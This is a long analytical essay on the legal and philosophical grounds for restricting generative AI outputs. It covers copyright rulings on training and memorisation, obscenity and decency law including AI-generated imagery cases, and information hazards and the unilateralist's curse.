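Choosing openly licensed training data does not resolve every ownership problem. The image generator CommonCanvas learned to draw Mickey Mouse from visitors' openly licensed photographs. A photographer can license her photograph, but she does not own the character in it, so her licence gives nobody the right to reproduce him.

Independent creation is a real defence in copyright, but Bogen and colleagues argue that retraining a model without the plaintiff's works, to see whether Mickey still appears, cannot prove that the model invented him independently. CommonCanvas never had Disney's own pictures, but it did have access to Mickey's appearance. The reverse test, in which a plaintiff shows that the output changes once her work is removed, is a little better but also flawed, because training involves chance and two models trained on identical data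 may answer the same prompt differently.

The developer could go further and delete the visitors' photographs, but it is unclear where to stop, because the mouse also appears in pictures of children in costume, birthday cakes, balloons and people wearing the ears. Deleting a picture to remove the mouse also removes whatever else it shows, such as a castle or a family.

An output filter that recognises Mickey would be more direct, but it would also block parodies. It would have to account for copyright dates too. The version of Mickey in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2024, so anyone there may copy that version. His white gloves were added later, so their copyright began later.

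All this effort may be out of proportion to the harm. Bogen and colleagues think that someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to face liability, and few people would say he had wronged Disney. The private deepfake troubles us much more, which suggests that we object to it for reasons other than ownership.

### Two American rulings on training

Copying also happens before any user types a prompt, because a developer has to copy books to train a model on them. Two federal judges in San Francisco considered this kind of copying in the same week of June 2025.

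In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on authors' books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The authors did not claim that Claude had given anyone a copy of their books, and Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to prevent that. Alsup remarked that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He also allowed Anthropic to scan the millions of printed books it had bought, but refused to excuse its downloading of more than seven million pirated copies for a permanent library. The case settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) describes this as a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain its models.

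Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though with evident reluctance. He thought training on books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books and leave authors with less reason to write. The thirteen authors who sued lost because they had barely argued this and had almost no evidence for it. Meta's model produced no more than about fifty words from any of their books, even under prompts designed to extract them.

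The judges disagreed about whether authors can object to a flood of books written with AI models. Alsup compared the objection to complaining that schools teach children to write. Chhabria found the comparison inapt because one person with a model can produce far more books than a class of schoolchildren. Chhabria's argument is stronger if incentives are what matter. But most of those books would not copy anyone's expression, and a right to object to them would be a right against competition, which copyright has not usually given authors.

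Other judges need not follow these trial-court decisions. For now, though, a developer is fairly safe under them if it buys the books, trains on them, and suppresses long passages in the output.

### Whether the model itself contains a copy

That course works only if the finished model is not a copy of the book. If it is, the developer infringes copyright whenever it reproduces the model, even if no user sees a line of the book. In November 2025, two European courts ruled days apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model is a copy.

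GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and a children's song about a Christmas bakery. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics by title, with web search turned off, and received recognisable versions. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of all nine lyrics.

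OpenAI argued that its models' parameters hold patterns learned from the whole dataset, and that nobody can point to the part that contains the song. The court thought this did not matter, because the lyrics were in the model in a form that could be extracted. A file can be a copy of a work even if it discards much of the original, as an MP3 does, or scatters the information throughout the file, as some JPEGs do. The court also found the lyrics too long and complex for the model to have produced them by coincidence.

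OpenAI also suggested that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how a user can control what a chatbot says, it gave its own chatbot a puzzle of thirteen questions, including six times six and the surname of a German goalkeeper. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this helped GEMA's case, because its lawyers had only asked plain questions. They accepted that a user who engineers an output may become responsible for it, but not a user who simply asks a question.

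European law permits copying works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works for patterns, unless the owner has opted out. The court accepted that this permission covers assembling a training set. Storing whole lyrics in the parameters goes beyond analysing them, so the permission does not cover it.

In a different case, before Mrs Justice Smith in London, Getty said that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any had taken place in Britain. That left its claim that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability had brought into the country. As Wiggin explains, Getty accepted that the model's parameters stored none of its pictures, but argued that the model was still an infringing copy because making it had involved copying them. The judge agreed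 that a copy could be purely electronic, but held that something which has never contained a work cannot be a copy of it.

The German and English courts differ in their general descriptions of what a model is, but on the evidence both may be right. Models memorise some of what they train on and generalise from the rest. The German judges had nine texts that the model reproduced on request, while the parties in the English case agreed that the model stored no pictures. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, instead treats the two courts as directly contradicting each other.

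Neither ruling is final. The German news site laut.de, in *KI-Urteil* (2026), described OpenAI's appeal as still pending at the end of July 2026, when the Munich court had just ruled against the music generator Suno as well, over six songs. The Suno decision is not final either. Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on her reading of the statute, as Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. That appeal matters a good deal because the judge had already found that offering the model for download in Britain counted as importing it, and that Stability would have known if the model was an infringing copy, according to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

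An owner can insist on removal only if the model itself contains a copy of the work; otherwise the owner must accept suppression. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. The Munich court separately banned reproducing the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the answers. A filter may satisfy the second ban but not the first, since the court considered a copy to exist even if extracting it would take full access to the parameters. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* predicts that developers will need a mix of filters, licences and retraining.

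OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months. The judges thought it reasonable to expect OpenAI to do so, allowed no grace period, and set a maximum fine of €250,000 for each violation. German law sometimes lets an infringer who was not at fault pay compensation and continue, which in Calabresi and Melamed's terms turns a property rule into a liability rule. But OpenAI had known since at least 2021 that its models memorise text, and the judges found it at least negligent, so GEMA kept the right to refuse permission.

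### How hard a supplier has to try

A company that sells a useful tool usually knows that some customers will use it to infringe copyright. For forty years, American courts have considered what the company must do about those customers.

Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to tape the studios' films from television. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court sided with Sony by five votes to four. Most people taped programmes to watch them later, which the majority considered fair use. The Court held that a seller is not liable merely for supplying a product capable of substantial lawful uses, so Sony did not have to build a recorder that recognised films.

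The file-sharing company Grokster relied on that precedent and lost. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the court held unanimously that anyone who distributes a product to promote infringement is liable for its users' infringement. Grokster and a second company had courted former users of Napster, a notorious source of free music, and had made no effort to filter copyrighted files. The court counted the missing filter against them only in combination with the other evidence, and added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough by itself for liability if the product had substantial lawful uses.

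The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created a procedure for online services, and the NO FAKES bill takes many of its own procedures from that Act. A website that hosts users' uploads avoids damages if it promptly removes a work once the owner complains, and if it closes the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It does not have to search for infringements itself. The procedure is harder to apply to models, because a developer can't simply delete a memorised chapter from the parameters as a host can delete an uploaded one. The protection for hosts also applies to material that users store, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's own answer counts as such material.

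In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court further narrowed the supplier's duty. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music, and complained that it let known offenders stay connected. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each work (Stohr 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

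All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is not liable merely for serving the general public while knowing that some people will infringe (opinion quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The owner must show that the supplier intended infringement, which requires proof that the supplier either induced it, as Grokster did, or sold a service tailored to it. Internet access has many lawful uses, so Cox had done neither. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the majority seems to have abandoned a test that appeals courts had applied for more than fifty years, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

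Sony objected that this would make the 1998 Act pointless, since nobody needs a defence against a liability that doesn't exist. The majority answered that the Act creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable, as IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) reports. That is a fair reading of the Act, but Sony had a point about incentives, because internet providers now have much less reason to disconnect anybody. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had limited liability unnecessarily.

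*Cox* probably helps AI developers most when a user does the copying. A company that releases a general-purpose open-weight model, knowing that some people will use it to copy comic strips, is in much the same position as the seller of the Betamax. An add-on file that only reproduces one cartoonist's characters is closer to a service tailored to infringement.

A company that runs its own chatbot is in a weaker position. Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen, but a chatbot that prints chapter three produces the text itself, so the novelist may be able to sue the operator as the copier without having to resolve the question in *Cox*. The Munich court treated OpenAI as the copier. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports a similar view from an adviser to the EU's top court, who thinks Google may have to answer for infringing text that its Gemini chatbot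 produces.

### Near access-freeness

An operator that may be liable for its model's answers would like some assurance about them in advance. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a mathematical standard in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Under American law, a copyright plaintiff has to prove both that the defendant had access to her work and that his work is substantially similar to original parts of it. Nobody has a formula for similarity, so the three concentrate on access and propose that a model should behave almost as if it had never seen the work.

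Take a copyrighted work C and a clean model q that trained without any access to it. Give the same prompt x to q and to the model p that the company wants to offer. Then p is *k-near access-free* on that prompt if, for every protected work C, its range of likely answers differs from the clean model's by at most k. There are several ways to measure the difference. On the strictest, no answer y may be more than 2ᵏ times as likely under p as under q:

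p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · q(y | x)

Now collect all the answers that a court would consider too similar to C, and call that set E. Adding up their probabilities gives the same bound for the whole set:

p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · q(E | x)

The model's chance of infringing C is at most 2ᵏ times the chance that a model trained without C would do so by accident. If k is 0, the two models are equally likely to produce any given answer. If k is 10, the model may be about a thousand times more likely to produce the chapter than the one trained without it.

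Even a thousandfold increase leaves a model extremely unlikely to produce a long text by accident. Suppose the clean model has a one in four chance of producing each successive word of a 500-word passage. Its chance of producing the whole passage is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and with k at 10 the other model's chance is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. For a stock phrase that the clean model produces once in 2,000 answers, the same k permits a probability of about 51%. The guarantee is useless there, but such phrases are usually too short and common for anyone to own.

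Vyas, Kakade and Barak also show how to build a model that meets the standard. The developer divides the training data in two so that no protected work is in both halves, and trains a model on each half. The final model gives each possible answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up until they add to one. Suppose there are only three possible answers, and the novel was in the first half.

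| Possible answer | Model that saw the novel | Model that did not | Lower of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novel's own text | 60% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.025% |
| A fresh paragraph | 25% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Another fresh paragraph | 15% | 49.99% | 15% | 37.5% |

The lower figures add up to 40.01%, so scaling multiplies each of them by about 2.5, which makes k about 1.3. The first model alone would recite the novel in more than half of its answers. The combined model recites it in about one answer in 4,000, at most 2.5 times as often as the model that was not trained on it. Works in the second half get the same protection, because the first model was not trained on them.

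The method applies to a model's answers, so it does not settle the question on which the Munich and London courts disagreed. Whoever runs the combined model has to keep both original models, including the one that memorised the novel. The Munich court would probably regard the memorised text as a copy, however rarely it appeared in an answer.

Legal critics have complained that the standard forbids too much. Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran argued in 2023 that copyright permits a great deal of influence from one work to another, whereas standards of this kind treat influence itself as the problem. Suppose only one history book gives the date of a battle. Only the model trained on the half of the data containing that book can learn the date, so the combined model will hardly ever give it. The date is a fact that nobody owns, but the method suppresses it as thoroughly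 as it does the historian's sentences.

The guarantee is also too weak. Aloni Cohen's *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable a user to copy a work word for word. The guarantee covers only a single prompt that is independent of the training data, not a prompt built from the book's unprotected ideas or a series of prompts. A user could ask for the 500-word passage one word at a time, adding each answer to the next prompt. If k is only 2, the model may be four times as likely as the clean one to give the right word, so if the clean model has a one in four chance of giving each word, the model may be certain to give it. The user could then collect the entire passage without the model ever exceeding its limit.

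Cohen repairs the guarantee by making it depend on how the user behaves. If a user would be unlikely to copy the book in a clean room, working with a model that never had access to it, he should also be unlikely to copy it with the real model, however many prompts he sends. Someone who pastes in half the chapter and asks for a continuation takes on the risk of copying himself. The Munich judges drew a similar distinction between plain questions and engineered ones.

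Cohen proves that this protection follows from differential privacy, a way of training under which the finished model would have come out nearly the same if any single item had been left out of the data. The proof requires a dataset in which at most one item draws on any given protected work. To meet this condition, a developer would have to find the pirated copies, long quotations and fan sites for a novel, or all but one of the photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears.

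## Decency: the community should decide

The usual reason for a chatbot to refuse to write an explicit sex scene between two invented adults is that such material is indecent, and that the community, rather than the reader, should decide what is too indecent to produce. Neither consent nor property explains the refusal.

### Devlin and Hart

The classic dispute over whether indecency alone can justify a restriction began in Britain in 1957, when a government committee under John Wolfenden recommended that Parliament legalise homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. The committee reasoned that some private immorality is "not the law's business". Patrick Devlin, an English judge, attacked this reasoning in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*. He argued that shared ideas, including moral ones, hold a society together, and that it can fall apart when those ideas weaken. He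 concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to protect its government.

Devlin proposed to find the shared morality by asking what any twelve jurors would agree on after discussion, and to punish only what aroused real indignation and disgust, not everything that most people disapprove of. He wanted the law to respect privacy as far as possible, and he accepted that the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next. The sex scene would probably not disgust twelve jurors in most Western cities today, so even Devlin might let the chatbot write it.

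The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963) that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when people depart from accepted sexual morality in private. Hart added that if Devlin meant that a society is its shared morality, every change in moral opinion would destroy one society and create another, which is absurd. Devlin later explained that he had claimed only that immorality, like subversion, is capable of threatening society, so the law cannot rule out acting against it. This claim is easier to defend, but it gives no reason to ban anything in particular until someone shows that it is dangerous.

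Hart thought the law should address some indecency. He observed that sex between a husband and wife is not immoral, but is an affront to public decency if they have it in public. But he rejected a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing that other people do things one thinks wrong. If that distress justified a ban, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to.

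Devlin's argument still has defenders. Adam Candeub, general counsel of the US Federal Communications Commission, gives a version of it in a personal paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (2026), he argues that a society flooded with obscenity becomes more debased and less open to marriage. That would also affect people who never look at pornography, because they still have to find a spouse and bring up children among people who grew up with it. But most of the paper is legal history, and Hart would still want evidence that pornography, rather than, say, the cost of housing, keeps people from marrying.

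### Feinberg's bus

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to work out when offence is a good enough reason for a law. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asks the reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while the other passengers do a series of disgusting things, some of them sexual. The reader can get off at the next stop, but would then be late. Most of us would want the law to forbid at least some of this behaviour, even though it does not harm us in any ordinary sense.

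Under Feinberg's offence principle, preventing serious offence to others is always a relevant reason for a criminal law, though other reasons may outweigh it. He judges how serious an offence is by how intense it is, how long it lasts, how many people would share the reaction, how easily they could have avoided it, and whether they consented to it or knowingly took the risk. He gives less weight to offence that depends on unusual sensitivity. He then weighs the offence against the case for allowing the conduct, which depends on its value to the person doing it and to society, whether that person could do it somewhere else, whether they are acting out of spite, and what sort of neighbourhood it is.

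The sex scene does very well on these tests. Some people would find it intensely offensive, but it appears only on the screen of the person who requested it, so everyone else avoids it without trying. If a chatbot added the same scene to a child's homework, or an image generator displayed explicit pictures on its home page, people would see the material before they could look away.

Feinberg recognised that some offence goes deeper than this. People may be outraged to learn that someone is mutilating corpses in private, even though they will never see it. He took such feelings seriously, but he did not think that merely knowing about a private act could normally justify punishing it, because the outraged person is not the one who has been wronged. Devlin's supporters would reply that this assumes the point in dispute, since they think the act wrongs the community.

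### The feminist argument

In 1983 the writer Andrea Dworkin and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon drafted an ordinance for Minneapolis that treated pornography as a form of sex discrimination. They defined it as the sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words, whether or not it shocked anybody. They argued that its makers coerce some of the women who perform in it, and that men learn from it to find women's inferiority exciting. The philosopher Rae Langton later added that it may silence women by creating conditions in which a man does not recognise a woman's refusal as a refusal.

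This argument makes harm, rather than indecency, the reason for restriction, which changes what a restriction should cover. People offended by a book can stop reading it, but a woman who never opens it may still suffer because of what a man learned from it. It is therefore no defence that he read it alone and by choice. However, the argument gives no reason to object to an explicit scene between equals, even if it offends the community.

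Indianapolis adopted a version of the ordinance in 1984, and a federal appeals court struck it down the next year in *American Booksellers v. Hudnut*. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that depictions of subordination tend to perpetuate it, but held that a city may not permit one view of women and forbid another. In 1992 Canada's Supreme Court, by contrast, upheld the country's obscenity law because of the risk of harm, particularly to women, and declined to rely on moral disapproval alone.

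One feminist argument against pornography is that performers can be coerced. This argument is weaker for generated pornography, because a picture of an invented woman needs no performer. Sexual images of real people raise the separate question of consent. The other feminist argument, about how pornography affects its viewers, still applies to generated images, but researchers still disagree about those effects.

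### The Miller test

American courts long judged obscenity by whether material would "deprave and corrupt" people open to such influences, a test from the English case *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868). This made the most impressionable reader the standard for everyone. Candeub recounts that states used the test to take legal action against Theodore Dreiser's *An American Tragedy* and James Joyce's *Ulysses*. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but told courts to consider the average person instead. For years afterward, the justices could not agree on a definition. They disposed of 31 cases by simply reversing the conviction when at least five of them, each applying his own test, thought the First Amendment protected the material.

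The present definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had posted advertisements for illustrated sex books to people who had not asked for them. One envelope went to a restaurant in Newport Beach, where the manager opened it with his mother. By five votes to four, the Court held that a state may ban a work as obscene only if it meets three conditions:

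1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, which means roughly a shameful or morbid one.
2. It shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and the state's law specifically defines that conduct.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The Court let jurors judge prurience and offensiveness by the standards of their own community because it thought the country too diverse for a single national standard. It saw no reason why people in Maine or Mississippi should have to accept what people tolerate in Las Vegas. But in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987) the Court held that serious value depends on whether a reasonable person would find it in the work, so it does not vary from one community to another.

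Suppose a man uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of two invented adults having sex, posts it on a public website, and is charged with obscenity in a conservative county. The jurors have to decide whether the average person there would think the picture appeals to a prurient interest. If the picture stood alone, they would probably say yes. Next they check that the state's law covers depictions of sexual intercourse, which it very likely does, and decide whether the picture is patently offensive by local standards. Finally, they consider whether it has serious value. A single picture without any artistic ambition or message may well have none, in which case they can convict.

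Suppose the same picture illustrates a manual for couples recovering from surgery. The jury must consider the manual as a whole, and its obvious medical value makes the picture lawful. The Court in *Miller* made the same point about medical textbooks. A picture of one of the two adults standing naked at a window would be lawful whatever its value, because nudity by itself is not sexual conduct. And jurors in Las Vegas might not find the original picture patently offensive. A filter given only the picture can't distinguish the manual from the website, or Las Vegas from the conservative county, even if it recognises nudity perfectly.

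*Miller* applies to words as well as pictures, but Candeub thinks it probably ended most censorship of writing with any claim to be serious literature. Prosecutors have also largely lost interest in pornography made by and for adults. Candeub quotes a study by Judge Jennifer Kinsley, which found that federal authorities now use obscenity statutes mainly alongside charges involving sexual images of children, and that states increasingly use them against people who publish sexual images of others without consent. When a chatbot refuses to write a sex scene, the reason is therefore almost certainly its developer's policy, not the law.

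### The home and the child

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police had searched a man's house and found three reels of obscene film. Georgia argued that it could protect his mind from their effects. The Supreme Court ruled that what a man reads or watches alone at home is no concern of the state, and that the government may not punish the mere private possession of obscene material at home.

Later decisions kept the right narrow by holding that nobody has a matching right to sell obscene material to the man at home, import it for him or carry it across state lines. In 1969 this left him with a right to keep films that no one could lawfully supply. A man who runs an open-weight image model on his own computer needs no supplier for each picture. A company that generates an obscene picture on its servers and sends it to him probably counts as a distributor, so *Stanley* would not protect the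 company.

A state may judge what it keeps from minors by its effect on minors. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) when it upheld the conviction of Sam Ginsberg, who ran a luncheonette on Long Island and sold a sixteen-year-old boy magazines with pictures of naked women. The magazines were not obscene for adults, and Candeub calls such magazines tame by today's standards.

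But a state may not apply the children's standard to everybody. Michigan had made it a crime to sell any book that tended to corrupt the young, and convicted Alfred Butler of selling one to a police officer. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957) the Court struck down the law because it reduced adults to reading what was fit for children. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this was "to burn the house to roast the pig". Under the two cases, the same magazine can be legal to sell to an adult and illegal to sell to a child.

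### Children who do not exist

The law treats sexual images of real children separately from obscenity. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban them whether or not they are obscene, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the injury. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it allowed states to punish possession even at home. These decisions rest on harm to the child in the picture rather than the community's disgust.

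In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including images made entirely by computer. The Supreme Court struck this down as too broad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The ban applied even to images that were not obscene under *Miller*, so it could have covered a serious film in which adult actors played teenage lovers, and the Court cited *Romeo and Juliet* as an example of such a story. The government could not rely on *Ferber* either, because no child had taken part in making the images.

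The government also argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and that such images encourage abuse. The Court replied that a state cannot ban speech for adults because it may reach a child, or because it might at some point encourage a crime. The government also feared that virtual images would sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more likely, because few people would risk prison by abusing a child if a computer could produce an indistinguishable picture. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. The Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

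Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against *obscene* depictions of minors, which applies even if the minor does not exist. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) tested that law in a case about AI-generated images. According to the prosecution, Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, ran Stable Diffusion on his laptop, generated hundreds of realistic sexualised images of young children, and sent some of them to a minor on Instagram. The government concedes that the images in the charges show no actual child. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing them, and with transferring them to a minor.

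On 25 August 2026 the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, but the other three charges remained. The government had argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop and the software had crossed state lines, but the judges noted that Stanley's films almost certainly had too. They also rejected the suggestion that *Stanley* covers only obscenity involving adults, because the decision was based on the privacy of the home. The government's remaining arguments were the ones it had lost in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for the government to prove a stronger link between virtual images and abuse, but the government offered no new evidence of one.

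The judges had misgivings about this result. In a concurring opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Judge John Lee asked the Supreme Court for guidance. He pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, demand for virtual images may increase demand for real ones, a possibility the Court did not consider in 2002. This seems the most promising argument for reopening the question, and it concerns harm to real children rather than decency.

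The right that survives is small. An earlier appeals court decision, *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, rejected a similar defence from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children, because obscenity is unprotected even if the children are fictional. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the matter. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the Court should reconsider its 2002 reasoning because of the scale of AI generation. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling for the Court to clarify the law in November. None of this obliges a developer to supply such images, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies.

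### Age checks

A website can't judge a customer's age by sight, as a shopkeeper can. In 2004 the Supreme Court blocked a federal law that pushed commercial websites towards checking ages, partly because parents could install filters instead. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The definition of that material follows *Miller* but considers its effect on minors. Visitors can prove their age with government identification or transaction records. An operator that violates the law may owe up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors access the material.

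The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. The law therefore had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, but it did not have to be the least restrictive option. The pornography industry had objected that children could find the same material on other websites, but the Court answered that the law did not have to cover every source.

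Justice Elena Kagan dissented. In the passage that Ballotpedia's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* quotes, she argues that a state should not be allowed to restrict adults' access to protected speech unless it really has to. Her concern is practical, since an adult may reasonably hesitate to give a pornographic website his driving licence. Candeub thinks technology can solve this. A bank, for example, could confirm to the website that a visitor holds an account, and so is an adult, without revealing who he is.

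The ruling may not affect many AI models. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the Court departed from clear precedent but that the consequences will be limited, because no other kind of content is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. The Texas law would probably cover a website devoted to generating pornography, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that writes an occasional sex scene, since such scenes make up far less than a third of what it produces.

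### One company, many communities

All of this law depends on knowing who the audience is and where they are. A company with hundreds of millions of users may answer a novelist in Amsterdam and a schoolboy in Mississippi at the same time. It has no jury to consult, and it does not know where a picture will end up. Its defenders can reasonably say that it has to choose one standard, and that a cautious one does the least damage because adults who want erotica can easily find it elsewhere. A bookshop's decision not to stock erotica is not usually called censorship either.

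American law also pushes cautious companies to adopt the standard of the strictest place they serve. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), a company that sold sexual telephone messages complained that it could not suit every community at once. The Supreme Court replied that a company with customers in different communities must comply with their different standards. A jury in Memphis later convicted a California couple over pictures that someone in Tennessee had downloaded from their electronic bulletin board.

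But that repeats Michigan's mistake on a much larger scale. It lets the most easily offended community decide what everyone else may read, so other communities have no say. A company that runs its own model also has alternatives. It usually knows which country a user is in, can offer an adult mode, and can let a business that builds on the model choose a stricter setting for a children's app. OpenAI's rules already allow erotica in some contexts. The argument for a single standard applies better to the developer of an open-weight model, who cannot see the audience, though whoever runs a public service on that model can still add a filter.

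Decency therefore favours suppression over removal. If a developer took all sexual material out of the training data, the model would be less useful to the novelist, and possibly to a nurse, even though a filter could have kept that material from a schoolboy. The developer would also find it hard to adjust the model when standards changed, as they have since American customs officers seized *Ulysses* in 1932.

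The filter does not have to be very hard to get around. Some teenagers will lie about their age and get the sex scene, just as some bought magazines from shopkeepers who didn't ask, but a law like the Texas one can still be worth having. An adult who gets around the filter in private sees only what he chose to see. Sexual images of children need a much stricter rule because real children are abused and such images are used to groom others. Those reasons do not depend on what the community finds indecent.

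## Catastrophic hazard: some help is too dangerous to give freely

When a chatbot refuses to explain which changes would make a virus spread more easily, it protects people who have no part in the conversation and will probably never hear of it. The actor can sue over her picture and the novelist over her chapter, because each can find out what happened and ask a court for damages. Anyone could be a victim of an engineered epidemic, and no defendant could pay damages for one as deadly as COVID-19, which the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated led, directly or indirectly, to almost 15 million deaths in its first two years.

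Courts discourage much harmful behaviour by making people pay for the harm afterwards. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that this fails when the person responsible could not afford to pay or would probably escape a lawsuit. He saw a stronger case in those situations for regulating dangerous conduct in advance. Both conditions apply to somebody who deliberately releases a virus. The threat of prison adds little if he expects to die, and convicting him would not stop the epidemic.

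People who restrict a capability because it could help an attacker cause a catastrophe want to stop that help from reaching him at all. A copyright filter that misses one request in a hundred does a publisher very little harm, but an attacker needs to succeed only once, and one missed request may give him all the help he needs.

### When an accurate answer is the problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Accuracy matters because a chatbot that gave an attacker a correct recipe would do more harm than one that gave him a recipe full of mistakes. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous. A general idea can be too, because a skilled person can work out the details, and sometimes just learning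 that something is possible helps him. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points out an especially potent idea that was already public.

Attention hazards are a partial answer to the complaint that a chatbot only repeats what is already published. Thousands of published papers are useless to an attacker, and a model that picked out the useful ones would save him a long search. But restrictions can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Similarly, a developer that published a detailed list of the virology its model won't discuss would show attackers which topics to study.

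Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of knowledge. The label alone therefore does not justify withholding anything, since much of the medical knowledge about curing infections could also help someone cause one.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose several companies have each trained a model that is unusually good at virology, and each must decide whether to let anyone download its model without restrictions. They all want what is best for the world but disagree about what that is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that in situations like this, someone will go ahead more often than they should, even if nobody is greedy or reckless.

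Their model is simple. Each company estimates the value of a release, and its estimate equals the true value plus a random error. It goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Say the true value is −1, so the release would do harm, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A company then goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 16%. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* companies goes ahead is

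P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each company is right 84% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 29% with two companies, about 50% with four, and 82% with ten. The outcome depends on the highest estimate in the group, even though the average may be sound.

Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. One way is to require a larger expected benefit before acting. If the value of a typical initiative is as uncertain as the estimates, the best threshold rises from zero for a single decision-maker to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The companies could also vote, or follow existing laws and customs that discourage acting alone. Pooling their evidence is harder here than usual, because the evidence may itself be an information hazard.

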